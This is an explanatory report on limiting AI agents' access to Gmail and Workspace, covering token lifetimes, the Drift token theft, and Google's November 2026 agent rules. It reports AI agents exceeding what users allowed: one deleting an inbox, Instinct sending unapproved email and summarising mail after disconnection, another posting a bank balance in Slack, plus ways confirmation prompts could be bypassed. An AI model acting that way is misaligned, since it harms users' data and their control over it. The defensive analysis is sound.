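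If an agent sends *r* requests per second and each request deletes *k* messages, the number it deletes in *t* seconds is

*N* = *r* × *k* × *t*.

An agent that makes one request per second, which is slow for software, can delete 3,600 messages in an hour if each request deletes one message. With Gmail's bulk deletion and 100 messages per request, it can delete 360,000, which is more than many people have.

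| Time before access ends | One message per request | 100 messages per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| 15 minutes | 900 | 90,000 |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 6,000 |

These figures assume that the agent has no refresh token. To keep the loss to 100 messages even at the slower rate, access would have to end after 100 seconds. The user would then have to sign in 36 times an hour.

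Stopping the agent by hand may not be quick enough either. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent cleared her inbox, said she couldn't stop it from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a user takes two minutes to notice a mistake and cut off access, the agent can delete 120 messages at the slower rate or 12,000 at the faster one. Yue's screenshot shows the agent planning to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list, so she could probably recover those messages.

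A cap on the number of deletions would help more than a shorter token life. If a connector allowed 50 deletions a day, a mistake could delete at most 50 messages a day, however long the token lasted. Someone who wanted to clear out 4,000 newsletters would need to raise the cap for that job.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a website chatbot owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, and some had also connected it to Google Workspace email. Thieves stole the OAuth tokens for these connections. No agent made a mistake, but an assistant's refresh token would be just as useful to a thief.

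Most of the dates below come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group. The first comes from *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm MWE.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders have access to Salesloft's development platform |
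| 8 August | The earliest known theft of Salesforce data |
| 9 August | A thief reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | The latest known theft of Salesforce data |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email theft and says it has revoked the Drift Email tokens |

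Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Larsen and colleagues describe the number of email accounts involved as "very small".

The tokens were valid, so the thieves didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce. They copied large amounts of data and searched it for credentials for other systems, such as passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud services. They deleted the query jobs they had run, but the logs remained, so customers could still check what had happened.

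### What would have limited the Drift theft

Shorter lifetimes for access tokens alone would have done little, because the thieves also had refresh tokens. An expiry date for the whole grant might have helped, but that depends on when the thieves took the tokens, which is unclear. If they had them by the end of June, a 30-day limit would have made them all useless before the first known theft of data, at least 39 days later. If they took them on 8 August, many would have stayed valid throughout the theft even with that limit.

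A one-day limit on access would have helped in both cases, unless the thieves could keep stealing new tokens. But every customer would have had to reconnect the chatbot daily, and few would have put up with that.

The OAuth standard describes a less disruptive safeguard called refresh token rotation. The provider replaces the refresh token each time the application uses it, and the old one stops working. If a thief and the real application both try to use the same token, the second attempt fails and alerts the provider. The user doesn't have to sign in more often, so rotation would suit an overnight agent too.

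Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen session. A timeout probably does little against a thief with a working refresh token, who can start another session.

Revoking the tokens faster could have prevented most of the copying, but only if somebody had noticed the theft earlier. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last. Revoking them on 9 August would have limited the thieves to about a day of access.

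Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, described a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. The notice didn't mention that anyone had stolen the tokens, so customers would have had no particular reason to look for exposed passwords until Google's warning six days later.

The email tokens also seem to have stayed valid for longer. On 26 August, Google reported, based on what Salesloft knew then, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, 19 days after the thief read the email on 9 August, Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly compromised. Revoking every Drift token on 20 August would have been safer, though the thief had already read the email by then.

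Narrower scopes would have reduced what the thieves could copy, even if nobody noticed the theft. The thieves queried Salesforce for support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. A chatbot that passes enquiries to a sales team may not need old support cases, and people sometimes paste passwords into those. A customer who had blocked Drift from reading support cases would have had fewer secrets to replace, though a company that used Drift to answer support questions might not have had that choice.

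One limit did work, because the thief could reach only the Workspace accounts that somebody had connected to Drift. If Drift had held a token for every mailbox in each company, the thief could have stolen far more email.

Revoking Drift's tokens didn't cancel the passwords and keys in the stolen data. A cloud access key that someone had pasted into a support case would still work after 20 August. Larsen and colleagues therefore tell customers to search their records for such secrets and replace each one.

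### An email summary from a disconnected assistant

Instinct is an invitation-only assistant from Spear Street Technology. It can connect to a user's email, calendar and messaging apps, and the user gives it tasks by text message or WhatsApp. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product business, disconnected Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Three hours later, she received a summary of her inbox.

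Vo reported that the Google connection was off and that Instinct had kept copies of her email, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026). The last email it had stored was from before she disconnected, and it has not been confirmed that Instinct still had access to Gmail. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that when Vo asked about the summary, the assistant said it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. A model can be wrong about how it works, but this explanation is consistent with the date of the last stored email.

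The company doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Vo, but it told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) adds that the company had made changes to prevent some actions. That entry is about another user, Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant sent an email without checking with her.

Disconnecting was a better remedy for Stanton's problem than for Vo's. To send another email from Stanton's account, Instinct would need a token that Google accepts. To summarise Vo's old email, it needed nothing from Google:

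1. While Vo's account was connected, Instinct requested messages and Gmail supplied them.
2. Instinct stored copies on its own systems so that it could search them later.
3. Vo disconnected the account, which ended Instinct's access to Gmail.
4. Instinct searched its copies and wrote a summary. It sent no request to Gmail, so Gmail had nothing to refuse.

Revoking an assistant's access removes all the permissions in that grant, but the assistant keeps the copies it has made. The remaining risk depends on what those copies contain and where else the assistant can send them. If a user disconnects Gmail but leaves a work chat connected, the assistant could still repeat an old email in that chat.

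Keeping and indexing such copies lets an assistant search years of mail quickly, without sending Gmail a new request for every question. The assistant could instead search Gmail each time and discard the text after answering. That would be slower, but Instinct would have had no emails left to summarise once Vo disconnected.

### How to remove the copies

Peter Yang, a product designer, said Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records when he asked. Instinct's team later added a setting for deleting external data, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*.

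Instinct revised its *Privacy Policy* (2026) five days after the date the AI Incident Database gives for Vo's case. Under the revised policy, disconnecting Google and deleting the data are separate steps. A user can disconnect in the settings or by asking the assistant. To remove data Instinct has already collected from Google, a user can request its deletion or delete their Instinct account. That passage doesn't mention the new setting.

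Asking the assistant to disconnect itself is convenient, but it works only if the model interprets the request correctly and carries it out. Revoking access in the Google account is more reliable because Google then refuses the token. Either way, the user has to rely on Instinct to delete its copies of the user's data. Google's November 2026 rules for agents also cover retained data.

Two other kinds of access can outlast the Google connection. Instinct's policy allows users to give the assistant usernames and passwords for other services. Revoking a Google token doesn't change those passwords, so the user has to change them too. Instinct can also use a mailbox to get into other services. One tester reported that the assistant took a sign-up code from her email to finish a restaurant booking. Any account an assistant opens with such a code will still exist after the user disconnects the mailbox.

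Instinct says it doesn't train AI models on data it receives from Google Workspace, but it may train them on other information unless the user opts out. Opting out doesn't affect models Instinct has already trained.

### Ending access with the task, the session or on a fixed date

A user who wants access to end automatically could tie it to the task, the session or a date. None of these limits would stop a fast mistake while access lasts or delete data already copied.

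| Access ends | Overnight work | If a thief copies the token | If the user forgets the grant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the task | Works if the task has a clear end | Often only minutes to use it | Access ends when the task does | Deciding when the task is over |
| With the session | Fails if the session ends when the user leaves | Usually hours | Access ends if the session closes | Sessions that stay open for days |
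| On a fixed date | Works until that date | Up to the whole remaining period | Access ends on the date | Choosing the date in advance |

**Ending access with the task** comes closest to least privilege. An agent reading the week's mail and drafting a reply, as in the earlier example, might need access for two minutes. Ordinary software should determine when the task is over, for instance by checking that the draft exists, because an agent making that decision could mistakenly treat the task as unfinished and keep its access. If the user then wants to change the draft, they have to approve access again. This approach doesn't suit a job with no end, such as "keep my inbox tidy".

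Access that lasts for a session suits conversations better, because the user can ask for several changes without approving each one. MiniScope's "Allow this session" works this way. But a user who leaves a chat open for a week may leave access open for a week. And an assistant whose session ends when the laptop shuts can't work overnight.

**A fixed date** is the easiest limit for a provider to enforce, because the provider doesn't need to know anything about the task. The agent that sorts mail every night would need about 12 approvals a year with a 30-day limit, compared with eight a night, or 2,920 a year, with hourly sign-ins. But a theft like the one from Drift could start and finish within 30 days.

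Expiry dates are most useful against forgotten grants. Someone who tries a new assistant every two months and never disconnects the old ones will have 18 grants after three years, and a break-in at any of the companies behind those assistants could expose their mail. If every grant expired after three months, no more than two would usually be open at once.

The user can also combine these limits, so that access ends with the task or after a week, whichever comes first. The time limit covers tasks that never finish. An agent whose access ends on a fixed date should warn its user a few days ahead. Otherwise it may stop overnight, and the user may not find out until they notice unsorted mail.

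## Google's November 2026 rules for AI agents in Workspace

From 1 February 2027, Google will require AI agents to access Gmail, Drive, Calendar and the rest of Workspace through its own MCP servers or command-line tool. These give agents a fixed set of tools and prompt the user to confirm sensitive actions. But the tokens they use grant access as broad as before, so most of the new protection applies only while an agent is using Google's servers or command-line tool.

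### What Google announced

Google published the rules on 24 November 2026, along with the software that agents will have to use. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes company-hosted MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. It also describes the Workspace CLI, a command-line tool for agents that work in a terminal, such as coding agents.

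| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | Google previews a Gmail server that can read mail, save drafts and label messages |
| 1 May 2026 | The Workspace server enters public preview, and Google announces usage tiers |
| 24 November 2026 | The servers and the CLI become generally available, with new terms |
| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use them |
| 1 April 2027 | Google starts charging for the higher usage tier |

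The April date comes from Google's release notes and the May date from Google's *New* (2026). *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (Touil, 2026) gives the two upcoming dates.

The requirement is in the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, an addition to Google's terms for developers. Smith reports that it applies to any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent", and to tools that use an AI model. The sentence he quotes names only "a Google MCP" as the permitted route, but *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026) says the CLI is also permitted. If a developer breaks the rule, Google can restrict the tool's access or suspend the developer's account.

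Software without AI, such as a nightly backup job, can continue as before. The Addendum covers connectors and proxies, so a system like MiniScope would apparently have to forward its approved calls to Google's servers instead of the Gmail API. It may also cover a personal script that passes someone's inbox to a language model, though according to Smith, Google hasn't directly addressed hobby use.

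### A separate OAuth client for agents

An OAuth client is the identity under which an application requests access. Under Google's setup guide, developers use a separate client for agents, and Smith describes a checkbox for declaring that a client is for an agent. Google therefore initially relies on developers to declare agents honestly, although the Addendum forbids disguising an agent as something else.

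Giving an AI agent its own client makes a narrower grant possible. Suppose a sales program copies all of a user's contacts every night and also has an assistant that answers questions about mail. If the nightly job and the assistant share one client and one token, the assistant gets whatever access the job needs. With two clients, the assistant can have a smaller grant, and an administrator can block it without stopping the nightly job. The developer still has to choose the smaller grant, because a second client that requests full Gmail access is no safer than the first.

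In the announcement, Google also promises audit logs and controls that let administrators govern the access employees delegate to agents. An administrator can remove the risk to Gmail by blocking agents from it, but employees then get no help from agents with their mail. Logs don't prevent mistakes, but an administrator could use them to find one that nobody noticed, such as a misfiled invoice. People with private Gmail accounts have no administrator to do this for them.

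### Scopes, tools and prompts

Access to Gmail through Google's server has three layers.

| Layer | Who decides | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes | The developer requests them and the user approves | Everything done with the token, by any route | No generally available scope separates drafting from sending |
| Tools | Google | What an agent can do through the server | Google can add tools later |
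| Confirmation prompt | The user | One sensitive action | The user may approve without reading |

The setup guide's default Gmail scopes are `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. In June 2026 the server had ten tools, according to Google's *MCP Reference*. The tools let an agent search and read conversations, create and list drafts, and create, apply and remove labels.

The default scopes didn't match the server's tools. They permitted sending messages, but the server had no tool for sending them. It did have tools for labelling messages, which the default scopes don't cover, so those calls should fail unless the developer also requests the broader `gmail.modify` scope.

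If *T* is the set of actions that the tools offer and *G* is what the token permits, an agent working through the server can do only what is in both:

*T* ∩ *G*.

A labelling tool may also let an agent get rid of mail, because the labels it can apply include "TRASH" and "SPAM". A label on a whole conversation also affects messages that arrive in it later, so an agent that wrongly marks a client's conversation as spam might hide the client's later replies.

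### Sending one reply

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the colleague a reply accepting Wednesday at three, and that the server offers a reply tool. The request would go through the layers like this:

1. When the user connected the assistant, it requested `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. The user approved both, and the assistant's software received a token that permits sending to anyone.
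2. The software asks Google's server which tools it has and passes the list to the model. Without a sending or reply tool on the list, the model couldn't send mail through the server.
3. The model calls the reply tool and supplies the text. The software attaches the token, and Google checks that its scopes cover the call.
4. The server treats sending as a sensitive action and requests the user's approval.
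5. If the user approves, the message goes out. If not, nothing is sent.

In step 4, the server has to reach the user through the assistant's software. Google's developer documentation has a guide to handling approvals with "form elicitation", a feature of the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) explains that a server can request information mid-operation, while the client, here the assistant's software, manages the exchange with the user. In form mode, the client collects the answer and returns it to the server. In URL mode, the user answers on an outside web page so that sensitive information doesn't pass through the client.

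This prompt doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to check first. But in form mode, Google has to trust the client to show the prompt to a person. A badly written client could approve every request automatically, and Google presumably couldn't detect this from the server. URL mode would be harder to bypass, but the user would have to go to the browser for each message.

The prompt is also more useful if it lists the recipients, but the setup guide doesn't say whether it does. Users need to see full addresses, because two colleagues may have the same display name. For a group reply, the prompt should list everyone who will receive it, and a form could hold all of this information.

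The setup guide doesn't mention an "allow once" choice either, so an approval might cover one message or the whole conversation. If it covers the whole conversation, a user who approves a harmless reply could get no prompt before the agent sends a mistaken one later. A user can check by having the agent send two test messages to the user's own address in one conversation and seeing whether the second brings up a new prompt.

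Some people may also get two prompts for one message, because assistants such as Claude already ask before each action by default. At MiniScope's simulated rate of one to three prompts a day, the extra prompts would be a small nuisance, but they would give people another reason to click through them without reading.

### What the token permits outside the server

In Google's sample request for the draft tool, the software attaches an ordinary OAuth access token. This token permits more than the tools do, and the user can't see this from the tool list. Smith reports that the Gmail API will keep working for agents after 1 February, although with lower quotas and in breach of the terms. Software that holds the token could therefore send a message directly through the API, without Google's confirmation prompt.

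*G* hasn't changed, so the worst case *H*(*G*) is then the same as before the rules. It becomes less likely, because a model in a chat window normally never handles the token and can only call the tools it is given. A coding agent on the user's computer is a bigger concern because it can write and run programs and may find a token in a file. With the CLI, such an agent also works in the terminal where a confirmation might appear, so the prompt helps only if the agent can't answer it.

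Google could close most of this gap by issuing agents tokens that work only with its MCP servers. `gmail.drafts.create` would also help if it turns out to be a draft-only scope.

### Whether agents can send mail through the server

Early reports said that most developers' agents couldn't send mail this way. On 26 November, Smith wrote that tools existed for sending, replying to and forwarding mail and for changing drafts, but that Google's quota page reserved them for partners.

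That was out of date within a day. *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported on 27 November that the server had added tools for sending, replying and forwarding, plus four other mailbox tools. This is the latest report on record, so the Gmail server should now be treated as able to send mail. Although documented, the new tools may not yet be available to every developer's project. A developer can check by sending the server a `tools/list` request, which returns the tools currently available.

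This matters for an assistant that was only supposed to write drafts. Google presents it as an advantage that agents "automatically benefit" from server improvements if they look up their tools as they run. Suppose a user connected such an assistant on 24 November and approved `gmail.compose`. If Google accepts that scope for the new tools, as the Gmail API does for sending, the assistant could have gained the ability to send email on 27 November without a new consent screen. The confirmation prompt would then be the only check before the model sent an email.

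A developer can avoid this by giving the model a fixed list of named tools instead of everything the server offers. It takes little work, but somebody then has to add each useful new tool by hand.

### What the other servers leave out

The other servers also lack some functions of the ordinary APIs, according to Smith's comparison of 26 November. Some of these gaps would prevent serious accidents.

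| Server | What an agent can do | What it can't do | Accident this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Read, create and copy files, upload new versions | Move, rename, share or trash files | Sharing a confidential folder with outsiders |
| Calendar | Create, change and delete events | Create or share calendars, change settings | Opening a private calendar to the whole company |
| Chat | List, search and send messages | Manage chat spaces | Changing how a team's chat space is run |

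An agent can still do plenty of damage through these tools, such as uploading a bad new version of a contract or deleting next week's meetings. It could also post a private email through the Chat server, much as Shane Mac's finance agent posted his bank balance in Slack. A developer who leaves out the Gmail sending tools should therefore leave out the Chat sending tool too, unless the job needs it.

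Without these functions, an agent can write a report in Drive but can't put it in the right folder or share it with the team. When Smith wrote, most agents couldn't revise a Gmail draft either, so each round of changes left an old draft behind. This was untidy, but it also prevented the agent from overwriting an email the user had been writing.

### Limits on what developers keep

The Addendum also covers data that an assistant has already copied, which revoking a token doesn't delete. According to Smith, developers may process Workspace data only for "active, user-authorized tasks" and must delete it when the user disconnects. They can't use it to train or evaluate models, or to build a product that competes with Workspace.

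Under the deletion rule, an assistant like Instinct would have to remove its copies of Claire Vo's email when she disconnected it, even if she didn't separately ask it to.

Google can also bar developers from keeping what it calls "Google Technical Information" for more than 30 days. This includes memory indexes, user profiles and the numerical representations of text that assistants use for search. Smith expects this limit to affect product teams most, because an assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild its index every month or stop using one.

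An assistant that rebuilds its index every month needs permission to read the whole mailbox all year, so the user can't let that access expire once the first index is finished. It also rereads the mailbox each time, which for 50,000 conversations means 600,000 reads a year instead of the 50,000 needed to index it once. An assistant that searches Gmail afresh for each question avoids both problems.

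These are contractual duties, and Google can't delete a copy from another company's computers. Google said in May that it may require an audit or other verification that developers follow its data policies. That could deter violations by a company with a reputation to lose, but it probably won't catch an individual's forgotten script.

### Quotas and charges

The usage tiers limit how many requests a developer's project can make. The Standard tier has a free quota, and a project that needs more can move to the paid Scaled tier. In May, Google expected fewer than 1 per cent of active developers to outgrow the standard quotas. That estimate came before the rule that sends agents to the MCP servers, and agents may make more requests than ordinary apps.

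Google also seems to have changed how it charges. In May, it planned to charge for use above the standard daily limit, but gabrielanhaia reports that a project on the paid tier will pay for MCP use from the first call. If the free limit were 10,000 calls a day and a project made 11,000 (both numbers are invented), it would pay for 1,000 calls under the May plan and all 11,000 under the newer one.

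These quotas probably wouldn't stop an agent from emptying one person's inbox, because they apply to a developer's whole project, which may serve thousands of people. A cap on each user's deletions or outgoing messages would do much more to limit what an agent could accidentally delete or send before somebody stopped it.

### The dispute

The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the rules could make it harder to build agents that use Workspace data. Lane (2026), in *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP*, says the new arrangement puts a price on scale. Google emailed Lane and other developers with active Workspace projects about it that week.

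Smith's main complaint is that Google lets large partners do more than independent developers. Anthropic was advertising that Claude could send, reply to and forward email, while independent developers were limited to drafts even if their users had approved the same scopes. Those developers also couldn't return to the Gmail API after 1 February without breaching the terms. The change reported on 27 November weakens this complaint for email if the new tools are open to everyone, but not for Drive, where Claude can move and trash files and the public server couldn't when Smith wrote.

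Google also competes with the developers it regulates. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that in October Google announced Gemini Agents, an always-on work assistant with its own Gmail account. Google now sets the tools, quotas and prices for rival assistants, and its terms forbid their developers from using the data to build a competing Workspace product. It is unclear whether Gemini Agents have to work within the same limits. If they don't, users may choose Google's assistant because it can do more, even if a rival is safer.

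Google justifies the changes mainly on grounds of security and control. In its announcement, it argues that the older APIs suit programs that make predictable requests, while the new tools are built for agents and come with confirmations, logs and controls for administrators. Google also expects the new tools to make security reviews easier for developers and to save money by giving the model summaries instead of raw data. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents the changes as a matter of trust and cites Google's record of protecting 4 billion users and 13 million organisations. In May, Google said the usage tiers were meant to prevent abuse of its APIs and unintended transfers of large amounts of data.

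These are good reasons for a common route with a built-in confirmation prompt, but much weaker reasons for reserving functions for partners. If a confirmation makes sending safe enough for Claude's users, it should also protect the users of a smaller assistant, unless Google checks its partners more carefully in some relevant way. Google hasn't said who qualifies as a partner, so outsiders can't judge whether it does.

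The new route doesn't remove the risks that Google cites as its reason for building it. In the setup guide, Google warns that agents connected to the servers can "read, modify, and delete" a user's data. It also advises against having agents process email from unverified sources, which may contain hidden instructions. An assistant that reads the week's mail can hardly follow that advice, since anyone can email its user.

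### Which parts narrow an agent's access

| Part of the rules | Effect on an agent's access |
|---|---|
| Required use of Google's servers or CLI | Changes the route, and the token stays as broad |
| Tool lists | Narrow what an agent can do on that route, until Google adds tools |
| Confirmation prompts | Leave the grant alone, but can stop a mistake the user notices |
| Separate OAuth client | Allows a smaller grant for agents without requiring one |
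| Administrator policies | Narrow access if an administrator uses them |
| Logs | Help people find mistakes afterwards |
| Data terms | Limit what developers keep, if developers comply |
| Usage tiers | Mainly change the price |

The prompts are probably most valuable to people with ordinary Gmail accounts, because they apply to mistakes an agent makes within the permissions it has been granted, which narrower scopes can't prevent. For organisations, the administrator policies may matter more. The requirement to use Google's servers reduces risk only through the tools and prompts that those servers provide, and Google could have made these optional. However, the requirement does extend the prompts to users whose developers would never have added them.

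As of early December 2026, Google hasn't started enforcing the rule, and nobody has published results on how many mistakes the prompts catch or how often users approve one by accident. The logs could eventually help answer both questions if Google records refused prompts as well as completed actions.
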